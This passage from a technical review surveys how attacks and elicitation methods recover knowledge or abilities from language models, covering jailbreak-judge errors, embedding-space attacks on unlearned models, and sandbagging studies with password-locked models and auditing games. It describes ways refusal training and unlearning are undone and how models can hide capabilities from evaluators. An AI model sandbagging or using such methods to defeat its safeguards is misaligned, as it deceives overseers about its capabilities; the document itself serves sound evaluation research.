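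To test a model's own safety training, the researchers reworded arithmetic problems around crimes until Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. They also reworded the problems around unicorns and potions to check that strange wording alone didn't cause errors. Attacks that overcame the refusal more than 99 percent of the time reduced accuracy by up to 26 percent. In one problem, the attacked model applied some pay rises to the wrong shipments and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

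None of the eight attacks was an embedding-space attack, so the tax for those is unknown. It may be lower when the attack appends vectors and leaves the question intact, since the methods that rewrite the prompt caused the largest losses. But the vectors are unlike any input the model was trained on, which could disrupt its reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues' method would work for embedding-space attacks with the same questions.

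### Errors by automated judges

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with majority votes by people on 596 replies. A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags that people also consider harmful. Its recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Together they determine how far a reported success rate is from the true one:

$$\frac{\text{reported rate}}{\text{true rate}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

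The HarmBench classifier, which many studies use, had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it overstated success by about 17 percent. Three general chat models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. At a recall of 0.06, the measured success rate would be less than a tenth of the true rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines replies to attacks specifically. People labelled 6,642 replies from four open models, produced by direct requests and four kinds of text attack. The researchers then tested four automated judges on a balanced sample, half of it harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. The recent comparison on Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 required two judges to agree. That agreement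 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although those judges were much stronger models.

The title overstates the finding a little. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The coin-flip result therefore describes performance on difficult cases. It is still worrying, because those cases determine whether a study reports a success. By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, which is 22 percent, though the text gives the figure as 78 percent.

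Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's false alarms. Best-of-N, for example, varies the prompt at random up to 10,000 times and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. Embedding-space attacks that count as successful if any of 20 replies is judged harmful can benefit from the same error on a smaller scale, but the comparison did not include them.

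Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both recommend multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. The result equals the true rate multiplied by recall, so it excludes false alarms but still omits harmful replies that the judge missed. Those missed replies matter more for a worst-case estimate. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* graded willingness to comply rather than accuracy, so they counted code that would never run as harmful. Even a judge that matched their labels perfectly would not detect the jailbreak tax.

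### Controls for attribution

No single control deals with all of these errors, but evaluators can combine several.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use a target that omits the answer | Dictation of the answer by the vectors | Lucky guesses over many attempts |
| Optimise one soft prompt on some questions and score it on others | Stored answers to individual questions | A skill supplied by the soft prompt |
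| Run the same attack on a model that lacks the knowledge | Gains that do not depend on the knowledge | Other differences between the two models |
| Optimise on randomly shuffled answers | Memorised answers passing as knowledge | Whether the model's answers are useful in practice |
| Score against known answers or have experts mark the replies | Fluent nonsense and errors by automated judges | Where a correct answer came from |

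Schwinn and colleagues combined the first two in their Harry Potter test. They wrote targets that left out the answers, checked them by hand, and optimised universal soft prompts on a quarter of the 55 questions. The best prompt drew out correct answers to 28.6 percent of the remaining questions, compared with 30.9 percent when they optimised and scored on the same questions. The small difference suggests that the soft prompts had not stored the answers. But there were only about 40 unseen questions, so one answer changes the score by more than two percentage points.

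Their scoring counted a question as answered if any of many replies contained the right keyword, so a fair comparison gives every model the same number of attempts. When they combined the attack with repeated sampling, the unlearned model scored 38.2 percent, more than the 34.5 percent that the original model scored with one attempt per question. Unlearning can't have added knowledge of Harry Potter, so the extra attempts probably explain the difference. On a four-option test, random guessing would get a question right at least once in 20 independent attempts 99.7 percent of the time.

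Chen and colleagues could use the original Llama models as the comparison models that lack the knowledge, because the authors described in TOFU are fictional. Such a model is harder to find for real subjects, and the best candidate is one whose developers filtered the subject out of its training data. Measuring the jailbreak tax on real dangers also requires a version of the model without refusal training, to show how well it would answer if it didn't refuse. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to such versions.

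An evaluator can test how much an attack can memorise by optimising it on shuffled answers. Suppose a model scores 30 percent on a four-option test without an attack, and a universal soft prompt raises its score to 90 percent on the questions used for optimisation and 60 percent on new ones. With a second soft prompt, optimised on shuffled answers, the model reproduces 85 percent of them. The 90 percent score is then almost no evidence that the model knew the answers, because the attack can make it give nearly any set of answers.

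The 60 percent on new questions should be compared with the score on those questions when the same attack is run on a model without the knowledge. If that model reaches only 28 percent, most of the improvement probably comes from the first model's knowledge. If it reaches 55 percent, most of the improvement comes from the soft prompt itself, perhaps because it helps the model pick out likely answers from their wording.

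## Models whose knowledge has been removed

A model that fails every question on a subject after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but no longer show it. The difference matters because someone may later find a way to bring out hidden knowledge, whereas a model that has lost it would have to learn it again. An embedding-space attack whose target omits the answer seems a good way to tell the two cases apart.

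### The Harry Potter test

Schwinn and colleagues used an embedding-space attack on a version of Llama 2 7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich estimated what the model would write if it had never read the books, then trained it on those estimates. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the unlearned model names Sarah and Tom, but under attack it names Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger.

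GPT-4 wrote the test's 55 questions, each of which has a short answer.

| Model and method | Correct answers out of 55 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one try | 19 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one try | 2 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 samples, no attack | about 15 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding-space attack | 17 | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, attack plus repeated sampling | 21 | 38.2% |

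Some of the knowledge must have survived. The attacked model's replies include names like Hogsmeade and Aragog, which a model is very unlikely to guess, and the attack's targets contained no answers. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) independently tested the same unlearned model. It argues that one of the measures used to show forgetting favoured this unlearning method, and finds that the gap between the unlearned model and the original is smaller when measured with trivia questions.

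It is harder to say how much of the knowledge survived. The counts of 17 and 19 correct answers come from different scoring rules, so their closeness is not good evidence of an almost complete recovery.

### One correct answer among many

The original model had one try at each question, whereas the attack counted as successful if any one of many replies was correct. According to the paper's main text, there were 20 replies per question, but according to the appendix, the researchers checked the output at each of 100 optimisation steps. The figure of 17 also includes answers decoded from the model's inner layers. With 32 layers and 100 steps, the attack could have had as many as 3,200 chances at each question.

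The preprint by Schwinn and colleagues also reports a best result of 14 questions for the model's ordinary output alone. Sampling 100 replies from the unlearned model without an attack did about as well, although the researchers tuned the sampling randomness to get a good result. Much of the recovery may therefore come from asking many times.

A made-up case shows how the unlearned model can end up with more correct answers than the original. Suppose the original model always gets 15 questions right and has a one-in-ten chance on each of the other 40. With a single try, it should average

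$$15 + 40 \times 0.1 = 19.$$

Suppose unlearning wipes out the 15 secure answers completely and leaves the one-in-ten chance on only 24 of the others. The unlearned model then averages 2.4 correct answers with one try. With 20 independent tries at each question, it averages

$$24 \times (1 - 0.9^{20}) \approx 21.$$

These totals are close to the published ones, yet this model has lost all its secure knowledge. The original would average about 50 under the same 20-try rule. The published counts are therefore compatible with a large, real loss of knowledge, and the count of 21 doesn't show that the attack restored the model to its original state.

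Any-of-many scoring still makes sense for some purposes. Schwinn and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't reveal sensitive information even after repeated attempts. If the information is a private address or a password, one leak is enough to cause harm.

### Why longer soft prompts did worse

Longer soft prompts recovered fewer answers, whether the researchers optimised one for each question or a single one for all of them.

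| Attack | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft prompt per question, final layer only | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| One soft prompt per question, all layers | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Universal soft prompt, final layer only | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Universal soft prompt, all layers | 17 | 17 | 14 |

Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra vectors make the agreeing opening more likely but the answer worse. Using a single vector, or one soft prompt for all the questions, leaves less room to overfit. Consistent with this explanation, they found that large perturbations were associated with garbled text and few correct answers.

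The same pattern appeared on the 42 questions held out from optimisation, where the best one-vector prompt recovered 12 answers and the 20-vector prompt recovered 7. The differences are small for a test of this size, but nearly all are in the same direction.

This is a problem for anyone who wants an upper bound, because containment requires many vectors. Twenty vectors can reach far more inputs than one can, so the best 20-vector prompt is probably at least as good as the best one-vector prompt. The search didn't find that prompt because it was optimising the opening of the response rather than the answer.

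### Invented authors

Schwinn and colleagues also used TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. They trained Llama 2 on the authors' biographies, used two methods to make it unlearn 1 percent of the material, and attacked the two resulting models with a target reply that announced an answer without giving it. They scored the replies by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. The unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack and between 0.49 and 0.54 under attack. Universal soft prompts reached 0.52 on questions not used to train them.

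Word overlap is an imprecise measure of knowledge. If the reference is "The author was born in Lisbon", the reply "The author was born in Madrid" shares five of its six words but names the wrong city. An attack that makes the model answer in full sentences could therefore raise the score without recovering any facts. Running the same attack on a model that had never seen the biographies would show how much of the rise comes from style. Chen and colleagues attacked such a model, but they used the answers as targets, so their result can't be used to measure the effect of style.

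### Hiding and removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If history had gone the other way, the training data would have said 1949 and the trained weights $\theta$ would have been different. An unlearning process $U$ has removed the fact if the weights it leaves behind give no clue as to which history was real:

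$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0.$$

Here $Y$ is the true answer and $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other. Hiding the answer fails this test, because the weights still depend on it even if no ordinary question elicits it.

Computing this directly would mean training the model again under each version of history, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by attack. They take a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Since one event's date doesn't reveal another's, correct answers on the remaining fifth have to come from knowledge still in the weights. The score is

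$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

Three unlearning methods were tested, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Applying one method much more strongly did little to prevent recovery. Even after it had reduced accuracy on unrelated questions to chance, retraining brought back most of the unlearned dates.

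The results were different for random names and birth years that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. For these facts, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 percent. Because the questions had four options, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of at least 25 percent, so little or nothing had been recovered. Facts learned in brief fine-tuning may therefore be much easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. TOFU consists of fine-tuned facts, so an unlearning method that does well on it could still fail to remove what a model learned about viruses from millions of documents.

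*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared unlearning with refusal training on the same model, Zephyr 7B. The two unlearning methods were RMU, which disturbs the model's internal vectors when a text concerns the hazardous subject, and NPO, which trains the model away from the correct answers. The original model scored 64.4 percent on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25 percent.

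| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Universal text prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pruning a few percent of the weights or fewer | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Erasing a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 samples from outside the subject | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Ten samples from outside the subject can't have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions about it, so those answers were still in the weights. By this measure, RMU, one of the leading methods at the time, was easier to undo than refusal training. NPO was harder to undo, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by six points, so some of its apparent success may be due to general damage to the model.

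Earlier studies had reported that GCG, the standard text search, did not work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues changed the search to place its tokens before the question and give more weight to the early part of the text, where RMU first detects the subject. They optimised the prefix on only six questions, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The earlier failed search had suggested that the knowledge was gone, but an attacker limited to text could still reach it. The model's written answers with these prefixes were often wrong and overconfident, though, so its higher multiple-choice accuracy did not mean it gave good advice.

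These attacks show that models often keep knowledge after unlearning, and Che and colleagues' tests on 65 models support this. But none of the attacks optimises free input vectors, so they don't show how reliably an embedding-space attack would recover that knowledge.

### Models that never saw the material

To test how an attack behaves when there is nothing to recover, researchers need a model that lacks the knowledge. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), the classical standard for unlearning is comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the material, but this is too expensive for modern language models. Evaluators use indirect measures instead. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) warns that without reliable tests it is difficult to know whether a model has truly forgotten.

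O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made the expensive comparison at a modest scale by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all of the data and some on data without the material behind WMDP-Bio. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered the pretraining runs.

The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms drawn from papers on the hazardous subjects. The strong version discarded every document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A weaker version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final phase and restored some of them.

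O'Brien and colleagues also corrected flaws in the WMDP-Bio test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original version, and three other language models picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. The researchers dropped those 405 questions. They also made a cloze version, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The model never sees the four options together, so it is harder to succeed by comparing them.

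| Test, before any attack | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the cloze version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They scored above chance on multiple choice, which could reflect leftover knowledge or leftover clues in the options. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points, so the filtered models weren't simply unused to the format.

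O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models in several ways and compared them with unfiltered models protected by circuit breakers.

| Attack | Result on the filtered models |
|---|---|
| Sixteen sample questions with answers in the prompt | Better protected than the unfiltered model, worse than circuit breakers |
| Universal text prompt found by GCG | Better protected on average than circuit breakers |
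| Universal changes to the internal vectors | Surprisingly effective on multiple choice, unsuccessful on cloze |
| Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text | No recovery |
| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the hazardous subjects | Much stronger resistance than circuit breakers, for up to 10,000 steps |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Good performance, as with the unfiltered model |

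Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text shows the difference between circuit breakers and filtering most clearly, because it teaches a model almost nothing about the hazardous subjects. It quickly undid the circuit breakers, so those models must still have had the knowledge, but it did not change the filtered models. Fine-tuning on the hazardous subjects supplies the missing knowledge, so any gain may be new learning. The filtered models' slow progress suggests that they had to learn the subjects almost from scratch.

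The attack on the internal vectors is the closest of the six to an embedding-space attack, though it also reached layers deep inside the model. The researchers optimised it to make the model answer 32 questions correctly, then tested it on other questions. On multiple choice, it succeeded even against models that had seen very little of the material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the model a general trick for choosing among options, because it had no success on the cloze version.

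That explanation is plausible but not certain. The cloze test is hard even for the unfiltered model, which leaves little room for an attack to raise the score, and the filter may have missed some documents. Either way, an evaluator who had only the multiple-choice result would have concluded, probably wrongly, that the model contained hidden knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues more generally that tests of unlearning often put new information into the model. It proposes that evaluators minimize this and also test open-ended writing.

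The experiment was limited to small models that had no chat training and knew only a moderate amount about the subject even without filtering. Filtering also has no effect on material that a user or a search tool supplies. No model in the study, including those that combined filtering with circuit breakers, withstood fine-tuning together with a passage that contained the answer.

### What a recovery proves and a failure does not

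A single recovered fact can refute a claim of complete removal if the fact is hard to guess and the attack didn't supply it through answer forcing. The name Aragog meets this standard fairly well. A rise in multiple-choice accuracy doesn't meet it unless the same attack leaves a filtered model's score unchanged. Even a sound recovery gives little information about how much knowledge remains.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model's knowledge is hidden or gone. The attack brings out hidden knowledge 70 percent of the time, and it seems to succeed on 2 percent of models that have none. A success raises the probability that the knowledge is hidden to 97 percent. A failure raises the probability that it is gone only to

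$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.30} \approx 0.77.$$

If the attack missed hidden knowledge only 5 percent of the time, the same failure would raise the figure to 95 percent. A failed attack is therefore good evidence of removal only if the attack rarely misses, and attacks have already missed knowledge that was there. GCG missed knowledge hidden by RMU, though an adjusted version of GCG found it, and Schwinn and colleagues' longer soft prompts missed answers that shorter ones found. Deeb and Roger concede that their stronger method could also miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place in the model.

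Evaluators can estimate the miss rate by attacking models whose knowledge they have hidden on purpose. To test their retraining method this way, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years, using only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 percent right. They froze those layers and trained the second half to stop giving some of the answers. Accuracy on those questions fell to 35 percent, although the layers that had learned the answers were unchanged. Retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83 percent. The method passed this test, but Deeb and Roger caution that knowledge hidden this way may be easier or harder to recover than knowledge that a model hides for other reasons.

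## Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it performs worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this might arise. A capable model might hide an ability for strategic reasons, a developer might train a model to fool evaluators, or shallow unlearning might leave an ability that appears only in some contexts.

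An evaluator who suspects sandbagging doesn't know the model's true score, and so can't tell whether an elicitation method has recovered all of it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. A password-locked model performs well when a secret phrase appears in the prompt and imitates a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers know the phrase, so they can measure the true score $A_{\text{password}}$. They then try to reach it without the phrase and calculate

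$$R = \frac{A_{\text{elicited}} - A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}} - A_{\text{locked}}}.$$

If a model scores 10 percent when locked and 90 percent with the password, a method that raises the locked score to 50 percent has recovered half of the 80-point gap.

Locked models are especially useful for testing embedding-space attacks because the password's embeddings are a soft prompt that is known to work. Suppose an attack can use at least as many vectors as the password has tokens, put them where the password would go, and make them any size. If it doesn't recover the hidden score, the search or its objective must be at fault.

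### What fine-tuning recovers

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about 7 billion weights on programming, competition mathematics, critiques of faulty code, and MMLU. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers without using the password. On tasks with long written answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a worked solution. On code critiques, fine-tuning improved the model quickly, but its score never reached the level it achieved with the password.

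The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When given demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their true scores, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any task that a model can do better than the people writing the demonstrations.

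Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked had little effect.

An evaluator who can't write good answers may still recognise them, so the researchers also tried reinforcement learning. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

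Real sandbagging could be harder to undo. In a small experiment with simple number functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The researchers had also trained the larger models to do well on the hidden tasks, which may have made those abilities unusually easy to bring out.

### Prompts and internal edits

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state, failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

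Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of how the researchers applied it. Their own method, grafting, compares the model's internal vectors when it answers honestly with those when it sandbags. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$ of length 1. Instead of adding a fixed amount along $v$, grafting sets the vector's position along it to the honest value $t^*$:

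$$h \mapsto h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^* v.$$

If $h \cdot v$ is $-28$ and the honest value is 68, the edit adds 96 units along $v$ and leaves everything else in $h$ unchanged. The researchers applied the edit at up to five layers and used school science questions to test eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

| Method | Hidden score recovered, range across eleven models |
|---|---|
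| Grafting | 94–101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90–103% |
| Setting the position along $v$ to zero | 6–101% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0–3% |

Grafting works with only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged examples, but in these experiments the researchers used the password to get the honest ones. When they estimated the direction without the password, they recovered only about 28 percent. A direction taken from a model that had been told to answer badly recovered almost nothing from a model trained to do so. An evaluator would therefore need some honest behaviour from the model under test, or from one that sandbags in the same way.

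Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found that a single edit at a well-chosen layer is often enough to unlock a sandbagging model. The edit succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 percent. It failed on models with a harder lock from Hofstätter and colleagues, which adds circuit breakers to the password lock. Median recovery on those models was between 1 and 5 percent.

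In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured which attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention term, have outputs that vary together. They found that heads within a group became less connected when a model sandbagged. Their method picks the heads that lost the most connections and trains small adjustments to them. They tested it on models based on Mistral 7B that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The table gives accuracy in percent.

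| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling the reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning did much worse on the ordinary locks here than in the studies by Greenblatt and Le, possibly because of the choice of demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues generally took theirs from MMLU, while the released models hide answers to WMDP questions. If they also used MMLU here, they were training on a subject other than the locked one, which had little effect in Greenblatt's experiments. Two simple prompting methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on both password-locked models. No method was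 best on all four models, so an evaluator who wants the highest score should try several and keep the best result.

### The auditing games

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. AISI and its partners tested what happens when evaluators don't know. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on some tests and three that did not, and a blue team had to tell which were which. The red team could also give the models harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team.

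In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal vectors. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labeling all three honest ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to sixteen demonstrations. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

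However, training worked very well as an elicitation method. Training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training on other tests, or training the models not to refuse, did not restore it. But a demonstration sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That ambiguity matters less to an evaluator who wants to know the worst a model can do, because a higher score counts whatever caused it, than it would to someone using soft prompts to detect sandbagging, since prompt tuning also improves honest models. Taylor and colleagues do not list soft prompts among their methods for the games or the follow-up analysis. Their results come from only a few models, all built from Llama 3.3 70B, and they caution that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that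 arises from a model's own goals.

### Counting the vectors

Embedding-space attacks usually fix the number of vectors and measure how well the model performs. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes the reverse, which is to fix the performance and count the vectors needed to reach it. Let $L(M, D, n)$ be the loss of model $M$ on task $D$ with a trained soft prompt of $n$ vectors. The conditional distance to a loss of at most $T$ is

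$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\, n : L(M, D, n) \le T \,\}.$$

Some tasks have no obvious pass mark. For these, Nordby uses conditional saturation, the point at which one more vector no longer improves the loss by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$S(M, D) = \min\{\, n : L(M, D, n) - L(M, D, n+1) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, which would count every improvement as saturation, but its explanation in words matches the version here. Nordby interprets a behaviour that needs one vector as natural to the model, and one that needs many as distant from it. If no number of vectors is enough, there may be no input that produces the behaviour.

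The simplest test was to make a model repeat a fixed string over and over. Nordby tried strings of one, five and nine tokens on three Pythia models. The table shows the losses for the smallest and largest.

| Vectors | 70M, 1 token | 70M, 5 tokens | 70M, 9 tokens | 410M, 1 token | 410M, 5 tokens | 410M, 9 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 14.6 | 13.3 | 19.8 | 17.3 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 5.22 | 6.42 | 0.158 | 2.24 | 2.82 |
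| 4 | 0.0004 | 1.69 | 2.37 | 0.0003 | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.557 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.002 |

A loss of 0.158 means the model gives the right next token a probability of about 85 percent, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16 percent. If the pass mark is a loss of 0.2, the distance for the one-token string is 1 in the larger model. In the smaller model it is 2, 3 or 4, because Nordby did not test lengths 2 and 3. For the nine-token string, the distance is between 17 and 64 in both models. Saturation is even harder to read from the table, because its definition compares neighbouring lengths.

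The smaller model never passes on the five-token string, although it passes easily on the nine-token one. A shorter string should not be harder to repeat, and Nordby attributes the result to unstable training. The result also shows a general weakness of the measure, which is that a poor search can miss the lowest possible loss. This error can only make a behaviour look further away than it is, so the measure may understate the risk from a dangerous capability.

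A small distance can also mislead. Kuratov and colleagues found that a single vector was enough to make a model recite fan fiction it had never seen. By Nordby's measure, that text is natural to the model, even though the vector supplied whatever the model could not predict. The size of a vector also differs between models. A vector in the 410M model has 1,024 numbers, twice as many as in the 70M model, so part of the larger model's advantage may come from its longer vectors.

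The measure is more informative when researchers test the soft prompt on new examples of a general task, but even then a lower loss may not mean that the model has a useful skill. On chess games, the loss of a 160M model fell from 2.40 with no soft prompt to 0.91 with 1,024 vectors, yet the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the model had no real chess ability and that the vectors combined its other abilities to imitate the format.

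### Reversing chat training

Nordby also tried to undo a model's chat training with a soft prompt, as a stand-in for a jailbreak. The test used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, and measured how well its original and chat versions predicted ordinary web text.

| Vectors | Original model, loss | Chat model, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 |
| 1 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 |
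| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 |

With a soft prompt of 64 vectors, the chat model did better than the original model did without one. But the vectors also helped the original model, probably by adapting it to this particular collection of text, so a fair comparison gives both models the same number of vectors. In that comparison, the gap shrank from 0.0245 to 0.0087, so the soft prompt undid about two thirds of the measured effect of chat training. The chat model still tended to write dialogue, but as the assistant it became more willing to engage in questionable behaviour.

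Nordby ran all the experiments on a single graphics card and could not train most of the soft prompts long enough to reach their best performance. None of the models had more than 1.1 billion weights, and none had been trained to hide a capability. Nordby does not treat a failure to elicit a capability as a guarantee that it is absent, since the result can depend on the training settings, the starting point and when the search stops.

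### Can a model hide from its optimiser?

Despite those cautions, Nordby argues that a sandbagging model "cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts," because gradient descent was able to train it.

The evaluator's software calculates the gradient directly from the weights, so a model can't withhold it the way it can withhold an answer. But a correct gradient does not always lead to the hidden behaviour. Training adjusts all of a model's weights, whereas tuning a soft prompt adjusts only a few input vectors, so success with the first doesn't guarantee success with the second. For example, soft prompts could not control certain T5 models, and the first embedding-space attack mostly failed on circuit-broken models, even though gradient descent had trained both sets of models.

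Nordby's argument is most convincing for next-word prediction, the task on which language models are first trained. If a model deliberately predicted text badly, training should push it to do better. Nordby therefore suggests that it would be a warning sign if a soft prompt made a model much better at predicting its original training text. No soft prompt did this in tests on the three Pythia models. Nordby cautions that even this test could miss a problem, because if a model resisted the original training, soft prompts trained in the same way might fail too.

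A password lock is a different case, because gradient descent created it. Training rewarded poor answers whenever the password was missing, so we can't expect gradients to reveal the hidden capabilities just because gradients shaped the model.

Le and colleagues' measurements also suggest that a search could stall. In one locked model, they moved the internal vector gradually from its sandbagging position to its honest one. Accuracy barely changed over the first half of the move, then rose steeply around 61 percent of the way. The loss may still have been falling while accuracy barely changed, in which case gradient descent could have crossed that stretch.

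### A soft prompt on a locked model

In one direct test, Le and colleagues trained a universal soft prompt on circuit-broken models. Across four training runs, it recovered at most 2 percent of the hidden score. Grafting and fine-tuning also failed, with fine-tuning recovering no more than 19 percent. But with the password, a short typed phrase, the same models scored within 4 percentage points of the original model's best. If such a model scored 25 percent when locked and 95 percent with the password, an evaluator who relied on the soft prompt would report a ceiling of about 26 percent.

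The researchers' explanation is that circuit breakers act again each time the model runs, so later layers undo any fixed change made earlier. This may well be true of grafting, but it doesn't show that every soft prompt must fail, because the password is itself a fixed input and the later layers respond to it by unlocking the model. A soft prompt that copied the password's embeddings would work. Either the soft prompt in the test had too few vectors to do so, or the search missed a solution that existed. The paper does not give the number of vectors or the search settings, and it reports no soft-prompt result for ordinary password locks. It notes that stronger embedding-space attacks, optimised separately for each input, have overcome circuit breakers in jailbreak tests.

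Experiments by Tan and colleagues on similar locks in larger models suggest that a better search could succeed. They stored what the attention layers compute from the password and replayed it when the model answered a question without the password. They proved that this is equivalent to including the password in the prompt, and in tests the method recovered the full score on both ordinary and circuit-broken locks. A wrong password in the same format worked about as well, and the first part of the password recovered some of the score. Many inputs that resemble the password therefore also unlock these models, at least partly, which should make such an input easier to find than a single exact string.

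A more informative test would use at least as many vectors as the password has tokens, score the soft prompt on new questions, and run the same attack on a model that really is as weak as the locked one appears. Researchers could also start one search from the password's embeddings and another from ordinary text. If only the search from the password recovered the hidden score, that would show that the attack had enough vectors but the search from ordinary text failed to find values for them that worked.

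## Embedding attacks compared with text prompts and fine-tuning

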